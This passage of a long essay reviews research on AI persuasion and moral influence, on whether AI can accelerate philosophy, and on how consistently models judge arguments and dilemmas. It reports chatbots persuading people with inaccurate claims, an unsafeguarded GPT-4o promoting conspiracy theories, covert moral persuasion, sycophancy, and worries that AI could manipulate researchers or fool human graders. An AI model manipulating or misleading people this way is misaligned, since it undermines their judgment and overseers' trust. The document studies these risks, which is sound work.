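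Defenders have no such test, because nobody has a measure that separates manipulation from useful argument. An AI that blocked every message likely to change the woman's mind about meat would block good arguments as well as tricks. She could also cut herself off from other people, since they may be repeating what other AI systems told them, but Dai thought this isolation would badly damage her moral development.

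Dai also thought the contest favoured people with simple values. Someone certain that everyone should share his creed can tell his AI to win converts and screen out every challenge, while someone unsure needs an AI that lets in the arguments that should persuade her. People who defer value questions have chosen to stay unsure, so they would be especially hard to protect. One commenter thought it more important to keep rival groups out of such a contest. Dai replied that AI systems might be good at striking deals, but the terms would probably reflect each side's existing strength.

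Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, have since built a modest version of Dai's attacker. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With two openly available models, this added 2.3 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 7.3. The smaller one became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, although leading companies' own models gained much less. To train a matching model for defence, they would have needed thousands of conversations in which someone had recorded whether each change of mind was an improvement.

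### More persuasive and less accurate

That training method was part of a much larger project published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and, on average, moved about 9 points further toward that position than people in a comparison group.

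The results are reassuring about the late-night version of the conversation about meat. Giving the AI personal information about its listener increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point. Telling it to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than the simple instruction.

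Many of these claims were wrong. The team checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate overall, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When told to rely on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that an AI with every persuasive feature combined would move people by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average setting.

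The falsehoods probably didn't persuade people. When the team told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive, so developers may be able to avoid part of the trade-off.

Quantity also seems to explain why AI persuades better than people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length,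 it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it.

People are poor judges of whether an AI is informing or misleading them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People rated the AI that promoted the theory higher on argument and new information. But truth had some advantage, since belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of those who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

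Defenders can measure accuracy, but it is only part of what matters in moral argument. A fact-checker can test whether aircraft trails are a government plot, but not whether a pig's pain matters as much as a person's.

### What moves people's moral judgments

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas to test whether people weigh an AI's moral reasons or defer to it. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read advice written by GPT-4o that favoured either the selfish or the generous choice. Their answers leaned towards the choice the advice favoured. It made no detectable difference whether they thought the author was ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy, although they rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

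In the second experiment, 490 people asked an AI about other problems before it advised them on the test dilemma. The AI gave some participants absurd answers, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These participants rated the AI very poorly, yet its advice on the test dilemma moved them about as much as it moved those who had received sensible answers.

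The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the AI's reasons. The AI always recommended the selfish choice, but it gave some people plausible reasons, others only a restatement of the dilemma, and others nonsense, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200. Plausible reasons worked no better than the restatement. In those two groups combined, people moved about 8 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale. Nonsense moved people about 7 points the other way, though the team hadn't predicted this and treats it with caution. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer case by case, as long as the advice seems good enough.

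This result is troubling for deferral, because people who accept good-enough advice on population ethics would adopt the AI's answer while believing they had reflected. But the reason to want an extra $100 is obvious, and the version without reasons repeated both prices, so participants may already have had all the reasons they needed. The AI's reasons might matter more in population ethics, where arguments about whether to create more happy lives are much less familiar.

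Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied longer discussions. They gave one version of GPT-4o rule-based principles, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, and gave another utilitarian ones. People discussed 20 dilemmas about harmful acts with one of them. In ten dilemmas the harm produced a better outcome, and in the other ten it didn't. If a person rejects a share *I* of the beneficial harms and a share *C* of the others, the standard method gives two scores:

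utilitarian score *U* = *C* − *I*

rule-based score = *I*/(1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects five of the ten beneficial harms and nine of the others scores 0.4 on the utilitarian measure and about 0.83 on the rule-based one.

In the first experiment, 124 people took this test a week before the discussions, during them, and on their own two weeks later. Each AI raised the score that matched its principles and left the other score roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups' rule-based scores differed by 0.90 standard deviations and their utilitarian scores by 0.98. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues think people had internalised the principles. That is plausible, but the final test repeated the same 20 dilemmas, so people may partly have remembered their earlier answers.

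After the dilemmas in the second experiment, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that the AI had never discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions. The rule-based AI raised people's rule-based scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for the policies. From these two relationships, the team estimated that the AI had indirectly reduced support for all 11. This is weaker evidence than a direct fall in support, because the team didn't assign scores at random and had to assume that they caused the difference in willingness to vote for the policies. The utilitarian AI had no detectable indirect effect on any policy, perhaps because people who care mainly about outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

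In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that argued against their rating without revealing that this was its purpose, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

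The later growth in these shifts was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 26 people contributed to the stricter results. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, though Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this drift as the explanation. Participants seem not to have noticed the influence, but the researchers infer this from people finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. They didn't ask people directly whether the AI was trying to change their minds.

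We can't tell from the lasting shifts whether the chatbot did wrong. If it gave good arguments for leniency, people might reasonably have kept their new views. Its concealed aim is suspicious, since people who knew about it could have looked for what the chatbot left out. But an honest teacher may also plan to change a student's mind without saying so.

### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

Most of these experiments told the AI which side to argue. An obedient AI that helps its user reflect would normally have no such instruction, so *DeliberationBench* is closer to what supporters of deferral have in mind. Hewitt and colleagues compared AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question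 competing experts, and then poll them again.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and chatbot design from four such polls in the United States. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of six popular models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with their model, and the rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

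Support for proposals tended to shift in the same direction after the AI conversations as in the deliberative polls. This held for both the chatbot proposals and the political ones, and for people of different parties and starting views. The travel group showed no such pattern, so just talking to a chatbot or answering the same questions twice doesn't explain it. The six models changed people's views in very similar ways, even though users liked some models much more than others.

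This is the best evidence here that ordinary AI conversations can help people think. It also partly supplies the measure that Dai said was missing. People who disagree about tax reform may still agree that a balanced public discussion is a fair way to change someone's mind. They can then compare an AI's influence with the effects of such a discussion without first deciding which opinion is correct.

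However, opinions spread out after the AI conversations, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so the AI may not have caused it. But the conversations also didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had reduced by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, people have to answer someone who disagrees with them. A narrower spread isn't always better, since people in groups sometimes conform, but supporters of deferral who hope for eventual agreement have some reason to worry.

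The comparison also concerns only average shifts, and different processes can produce the same average. An AI might manipulate people towards the view that a fair discussion would have favoured. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers of a deliberative poll also have to choose which facts go into the briefing. They warn developers not to train models to match the polls, and note that a model that departs from a poll may be giving better information. The method also needs a recent poll on the same subject. The team left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years, and none of the four polls covered anything like population ethics.

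### Can safeguards work without the distinction?

One kind of safeguard sets standards for how an AI may argue, whatever its conclusion. Costello and colleagues tested a simple one by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a conspiracy theory under this instruction, belief rose by 4.6 points, about a third as much as without the instruction. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective. Part of this reduction in its ability to promote conspiracy theories came from conversations in which it ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

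People can enforce this rule if they can tell true claims from false ones, even if they can't tell manipulation from help. The rule therefore allows paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as an AI does when it describes only the worst farm. Fact-checkers could enforce a stricter rule that makes the AI describe typical farms too. But to enforce a rule about whether the AI may mention the woman's dog, someone would have to judge whether the dog is relevant, and that requires telling help from manipulation.

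A limit on speed and length avoids the need to tell help from manipulation. In the contest with the debaters, it removed the AI's advantage without anyone judging the arguments. But it would also slow the AI down when it was explaining something true and important, and people who wanted to manipulate others would have no reason to obey the limit.

People could also consult several independent advisers. A second AI could argue against whatever the first one said without knowing whether the first was manipulative. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people who had just heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief ended about 6 points below where it had started. Those corrections relied on facts, so they might work less well on a question of value. Independent advisers may also be hard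 to find. The six models in *DeliberationBench* came from six companies and shifted people's views in much the same way. They could all have been giving good information or sharing a bias, and a user who consulted all six couldn't tell which. She could ask for advisers that take opposing sides, but someone would have to decide which sides to include.

Developers can also disclose AI influence without deciding where help ends and manipulation begins, because they can label every AI message. But labels may have little effect. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, people followed advice no less after learning that it came from an AI, or after seeing that AI give ridiculous answers. Telling people the AI's purpose might work better than telling them that it is an AI, because they could then ask what it had left out. However, Teng and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing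 assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

Finally, people could wait before acting on what an AI has told them. In the political experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, so waiting that long would remove more than half of it. The moral shifts that Teng and colleagues measured showed no sign of fading in two weeks. Waiting can't separate help from manipulation, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and a lasting view may come from either. The main benefit of waiting may be that people have time to hear objections from others. The woman can take a month to decide about meat, but a government choosing whether to let a company create digital minds may have less time, and the company's AI could use any delay to talk to voters.

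## Whether AI can speed up philosophy as much as technology

A government deciding about digital minds will have even less time if AI helps companies build them sooner. Deferral assumes that people can work out what they should do before they have to do it. But AI may expand what people can do faster than it improves their understanding of what they should do. One writer imagines humanity with the science and technology of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460. People would have hydrogen bombs but not the classic arguments for religious tolerance.

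The danger depends on how much AI speeds up philosophy compared with technology. If AI made both ten times as fast, as much philosophical work would precede each invention as without AI, although people would have fewer years to absorb it. If technology became ten times as fast and philosophy only twice as fast, a fifth as much philosophical work would precede each invention.

AI progress has been measured on some technological work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March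 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A similar figure for philosophy would be hard to produce, because someone would have to decide when a model had completed the task. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify, though METR did find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

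### The argument from philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019) claimed that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He initially saw only three ways for AI to go well despite this, and others later suggested two more.

1. People solve all the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
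2. People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tell whether it is making progress. They program that into the AI, which then solves the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulated people to do the reasoning.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone settles space, and a long reflection follows.
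5. AI obeys its users, and some of them care about getting philosophy right. Their AI keeps them safe and secures their share of the universe until they have finished.

The last of these is close to deferral. It works only if enough users care and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime. Dai thought competition, poor coordination and the weaknesses of human judgment made it likely that something would go wrong in any of the five.

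One commenter suspected Dai of mistaking a lack of imagination for a proof. Soviet physicists, for example, neglected an approach to particle physics for years because its equations seemed to lead unavoidably to an infinity. Physicists who kept working on it produced the most precise theory in science, although its mathematics is still inconsistent. Perhaps people can also get good results from AI without settling the foundations of ethics. Another commenter asked whether Dai meant a pretty good future or the best possible one, since a pretty good one might need far less philosophy. Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on luck. The distinction strengthens the case for deferral, because people who never find the best answer to population ethics might still avoid the worst ones.

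### Answers that are easy to check

A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the 27 rows, columns and boxes of a finished one in a couple of minutes. Checking that a chess move is the best available is much harder. You would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. With about 30 legal moves in each position, the next four moves can go about 810,000 ways.

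A participant in an online discussion suggested that philosophy may be more like chess, in that an argument succeeds if every objection to it has a reply that survives every further objection. Another participant doubted this, because someone who chooses a move only because they have tried all the others has learned nothing they can use elsewhere. Useful knowledge usually comes with an explanation that other people can follow quickly. Some philosophy does too. For example, people can quickly understand a counterexample to a definition, even if it took years to think of.

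Mathematics is more like sudoku, and in 2026 AI settled some of its famous problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, which the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covered in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Computers checked both proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to trust the author. A mathematician disputes the credit for the Navier–Stokes result, but the dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

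AI can now mass-produce both philosophical theories and proofs with much less human oversight, according to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026). But no program can sort the good theories from the bad. Computers can help with the mathematical parts of philosophy. In population ethics, for example, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some unpleasant implication. AI could find more such proofs and computers could check them, but people would still have to decide which implication to accept.

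Dai thinks the underlying problem is that nobody understands philosophical method. Mathematicians have axioms, and scientists have at least an idealised account of learning from evidence. This account, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Dai knows of nothing comparable for philosophy. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, the methods that automate mathematics and physics may carry over. One critic of this view replied that feedback is what matters, whatever people call the subject. An AI that concludes that 2 + 2 = 5 will soon fail at its task, but one that adopts a terrible moral theory may never run into trouble because of it.

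### Would philosophy have to wait less than science?

In the comments on Dai's 2019 essay, Rohin Shah suggested that philosophy might gain more from AI than science does. Many scientific questions need real-world experiments, which produce little data for an AI to learn from, whereas philosophers have already put a lot of writing online. Shah also thought people were only just capable of philosophy, which might leave AI more room to improve on them. But Shah described these intuitions as fragile and probably wrong.

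There is now some evidence that AI speeds up science less because ideas have to be tested in experiments, which philosophers don't have to wait for. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was moving to later stages of research, such as testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as slow and expensive.

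But scientists can reduce their backlog by running experiments. Philosophers have to judge whether each argument is good, so if AI produces arguments faster than people can judge them, the backlog will grow. Wei Dai told Shah that even rare experiments stop technology from going "off the rails", so developers can push AI much harder there than in philosophy. He also expected developers to spend more on technical ability, because customers pay for it.

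Earlier in the exchange, Shah had asked why an obedient AI couldn't help people solve metaphilosophy. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem, so if people had made little progress on it by the time AI reached human level, AI probably wouldn't help much. Shah saw no argument that people had to start on the problem before AI arrived. Dai later added that if AI seemed to help with philosophy, people wouldn't know whether it was leading them astray. By the end, Shah agreed that it was risky to hope AI would develop philosophical ability for the same unknown reasons that humans did.

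AI might also turn some philosophical questions into scientific ones. A commenter on the essay mentioned the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs, which helped people understand cooperation. Research on artificial minds could similarly help people understand consciousness. People might learn from it which systems can suffer, but not how much a duplicate's suffering should count.

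### A map of every argument

Supporters of deferral can reply to Dai that AI could do most of the work of philosophy without giving verdicts. A philosopher who had moved into full-time AI safety work made this case to him in an online discussion. Dai had complained that alignment teams at AI companies had almost no professional philosophers to oversee them, which he compared to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. The philosopher agreed that Dai's questions mattered but saw little chance of settling them soon. Understanding even one of them, such as how an AI should combine its users' preferences, would require reading at least ten papers and probably writing a book. The philosopher Derek Parfit had spent decades on his book *On What Matters*, trying to settle the foundations of ethics, and had persuaded very few colleagues.

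Another participant took this difficulty as a reason to slow AI down, but the philosopher preferred to postpone the questions until better help was available. If developers solve alignment, they will probably build obedient assistants with no philosophical views of their own to act on. Someone could ask such an assistant about population ethics and get a list of all the possible views, with the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and further rounds of objections and replies. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of such a list, and because they make mistakes, their successors can't fully trust even that part.

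Dai replied that the map grows exponentially and that nobody knows how much of it any problem requires. Suppose there are four objections to each claim, and four to each of those objections. A map with *d* levels then has

4 + 4² + … + 4^*d* = (4^(*d*+1) − 4)/3

entries, which is 5,460 for six levels and about 1.4 million for ten. At ten minutes an entry, six levels would take 910 hours to read, or about 23 working weeks. Ten levels would take more than a century of full-time work.

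A real map would be somewhat smaller, because the same objection often applies in many places. The assistant could also show only the two strongest objections at each point. Six levels would then have 126 entries, which would take 21 hours to read. But the reader would see only about 2% of the full map, chosen by the assistant. Dai thought that choosing which arguments to pursue takes a lot of judgment, which AI might not have.

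Reading the whole map wouldn't guarantee agreement either, since philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* that judges who start from the same statutes and precedents can also reach different judgments because they disagree about the nature and sources of law. Dai expected many people to let AI draw the conclusions for them, especially if new technology kept raising urgent questions.

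The philosopher also observed that checking a philosophical argument isn't much quicker than producing it. That makes an error-free assistant very valuable. But if people can't be sure that the assistant is free of error, they will need almost as long to check its work as they would have needed to do it themselves.

The two agreed that it was worth explaining these problems more clearly to AI researchers and the public. The philosopher hoped this would lead people to use future AI to work on them, while Dai saw the difficulty as another reason to pause AI development.

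### How well models judge arguments

An assistant that maps arguments has to tell serious objections from weak ones. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They assumed that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. For example, someone who accepts utilitarianism and someone who rejects it might agree that the trolley problem is a more central objection to it than puzzles about infinite amounts of happiness.

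The team collected 951 critiques of short arguments and rated them by hand. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because that premise is only about what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave high marks to a critique of the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

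Newer models generally did better. When models ranked critiques of the same argument, with larger penalties for larger mistakes, random guessing had an error of 0.173, a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 had 0.152, and GPT-5 had 0.080. These scores measure agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who supplied most of the ratings. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify, and that it doesn't carry over to judging critiques. If so, the methods behind AI's recent progress may help philosophy less than they help technology.

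*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested longer chains of argument. In the game, one model finds a counterexample to a definition, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats. When the definition was "A game is an activity done for fun", a model suggested a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and all five human judges accepted the counterexample. But over 50 rounds with a mix of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, while its accuracy stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Some decline is natural, since a better definition has fewer flaws to find, but the models kept adding repairs in response to objections that were mostly invalid.

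Those ratings came from Claude Opus 4.5, which was more lenient than people. On a sample of 60 counterexamples, the human judges accepted 32% on average and the model accepted 60%. If objections succeed independently, a claim facing four of them survives about 21% of the time at the human rate and about 3% at the model's, so an argument map drawn by such a model would make almost every position look refuted. People wouldn't all draw the same map either, because pairs of human judges agreed on only 57% to 78% of the counterexamples.

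Other tests show a similar weakness. Judging an argument's quality was the hardest of the five skills in *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of 46 tasks on argument. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students for three years and had them rate answers without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The participants thought AI was good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but weak at original thought and at working through opposing positions.

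### How steady models' moral verdicts are

People could hardly rely on a model's moral judgment if it changed with the wording of the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as altering the weather in the story, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than verdicts varied when the models read the same text twice. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%, and asking the models to explain the verdict before giving it changed 22.8%.

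In one dilemma, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When he instead ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Verdicts were least stable in cases like this, where the models had at first blamed nobody. Models that reason at length were not clearly more stable, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the question changed.

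These were older models, such as GPT-4.1. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) included newer ones, such as GPT-5.4, and asked for answers on a seven-point scale. They gave a few models three wordings of each dilemma. Each model gave exactly the same answer to all three only 50% to 75% of the time, though rewording hardly changed how it ranked the dilemmas. Newer models resisted pressure better. When falsely told that it had earlier given a different answer, GPT-4o came to favour that answer in 90% of trials, and GPT-5.4 in 12%. In another experiment, each model gave its view and was then shown arguments from three copies of itself. When all three opposed its view, the two weakest models gave way in 91.5% of trials and the five stronger ones in 41.5%.

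The models gave less weight to views far from their own, but such views can be right, so the models' firmness doesn't establish good judgment. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether pressure improves models' answers or makes them worse. Nine older models were told that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. The rate at which they corrected wrong answers was then divided by the rate at which they abandoned right ones. This ratio averaged 1.58 for factual questions but 1.04 for moral ones, so on moral questions the models were about as likely to follow bad advice as good. However, their moral answers had matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about what guessing between the two options would produce, so a ratio near 1 is unsurprising.

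### Carlsmith's case for human-like philosophy

In January 2026 Joe Carlsmith argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI will need to do philosophy well even if it only follows instructions. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. He sees philosophy largely as a way of extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. An AI told to be honest, for example, will have to work out what honesty requires in situations no person has faced. He calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" rather than "correct" because some concepts may have no single correct extension. People deciding whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable could extend their existing morals in several directions, and might still care about doing it in their own way.

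Carlsmith separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability, since it would understand how people reason. The harder task is getting it to reason that way when it could reason differently. Developers also need the capability early enough to use it in safety research, and getting it by then may take deliberate work.

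Carlsmith thinks people have to "take the next few steps well", without first answering the deepest questions or even knowing how they would answer them. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. Developers could build AI that avoids such things and then use it to prepare for harder questions, such as how to settle space. But Carlsmith thinks the question of what counts as manipulation can't wait, because any AI advanced enough to help with the research could already manipulate the researchers. The AI can't always ask them whether something is manipulation, since it may know that their answer will depend on how it describes the case.

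His recommendations include training AI on excellent examples of people applying their principles to new situations, and studying how models' views change when they reflect. He concedes that ethics may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack clear tests. Forecasters can practise on predictions whose outcomes will be known next month, but ethical questions are never settled this way, and agreement among philosophers doesn't show that they are right.

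Dai replied that these methods rely on human graders, who are slow, expensive and easy for a superhuman AI to fool. Using AI to help with the grading had so far produced disappointing results. He also thought a model might look competent while missing important parts of philosophy. People disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong. A developer would therefore have to impose one tradition on everyone, copy the whole mixture or find some compromise, and Dai found none of these acceptable.

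Dai asked what would happen if AI overtook people at most things but lagged behind in philosophy, and thought it would then be too late to stop. He later noticed one narrow way out: the AI systems might themselves realise that they were bad at philosophy and see why that was a reason to pause. He doubted that they would realise this by default, but thought it might be easier to teach them this than to teach them philosophy.

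## Whether people who reflect with AI would reach good answers and act on them

Suppose AI turns out to be good at philosophy, people have time to reflect with its help, and nobody manipulates them. They could still settle on a bad answer, or find a good one and ignore it.

What counts as a good answer depends partly on whether there are moral facts. If moral facts exist, people choose well when they act on them. Otherwise, people choose well when they do what they would want after reflecting in conditions they trust. In that case, two people could both choose well and still want different things for the same galaxy.

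### Agreement, accuracy and motivation

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, starts from the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A civilisation could end war and poverty and still lose most of that value through one mistake, such as neglecting the interests of digital minds. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight. Similarly, people could reach one of these futures if they aim for it, so the question is whether they will.

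People who reflect with AI might reach good answers and act on them through convergence, in which people with different starting values come to the same conclusions after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence would have to be widespread, accurate and motivating. Suppose the best use of distant galaxies is to fill them with happy digital minds. If only a few philosophers work this out, the galaxies will probably go to other uses. Everyone might instead agree to leave the galaxies empty, which would be the wrong answer. Or everyone might accept the right answer but still prefer to keep the galaxies as private parks.

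Moorhouse and MacAskill are also looking for people with an unusual motivation, who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and would change course to do it. Someone who loves forests may believe that protecting them is the best thing she can do, but keep protecting them after learning that something else is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think most people today behave as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more.

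### If there is a moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are moral facts, people are more likely to agree but less likely to act on what they agree about, because the truth may be strange and far from what they already want. Philosophers dispute whether believing that an act is wrong automatically gives people some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to learn the truth, as someone might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and carry on as before, like the many people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

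Even with an AI adviser, people may not act on the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that, after a million years of ethical reflection, he would see no reason to favour her over a stranger, but he will probably still buy the present. The AI could explain the reasoning to him, but an argument that would persuade him after all that thought may not persuade him in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the AI's task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

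### If there isn't

If there are no moral facts, there is less reason to expect people to reach the same answers. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which of the vast number of possible experiences is best. One might fill a galaxy with small minds that feel simple bliss, while the other might fill one with larger minds that enjoy something like music, and each might think the other's galaxy was mostly wasted.

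Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open choices "free parameters". People's shared human nature might settle a few of them, but there are so many possible answers that two people are extremely unlikely to agree on them all. This argument relies heavily on the target being narrow. Someone content with either galaxy has much less need for agreement.

### The order in which people meet arguments

People who start with the same values can also reach different answers. For example, twins might share three moral judgments. A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

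One twin thinks about the judge and the bridge first and adopts the principle that nobody may kill one person to save five. When she comes to the diverted trolley, she gives up her view that diverting it is allowed. Her sister starts with the diverted trolley and adopts the principle that people should save the greater number. By the time she reaches the bridge, she trusts this principle enough to accept pushing the man. They have considered the same cases, and each now has consistent views.

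The twins are using a method that philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested a computer model of the method, using these three cases to illustrate it. The model scores each combination of principles and judgments:

score = 0.55 × fit + 0.35 × simplicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

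Fit measures how well the principles account for the judgments, simplicity is higher when fewer principles imply more, and faithfulness measures how close the judgments remain to the original ones. Given the three cases, the simulated reasoner did what the first twin did. Freivogel then ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each. When two adjustments scored equally, the model chose between them at random, so one starting point could lead to several end points. Reflection increased agreement but didn't produce a unique answer.

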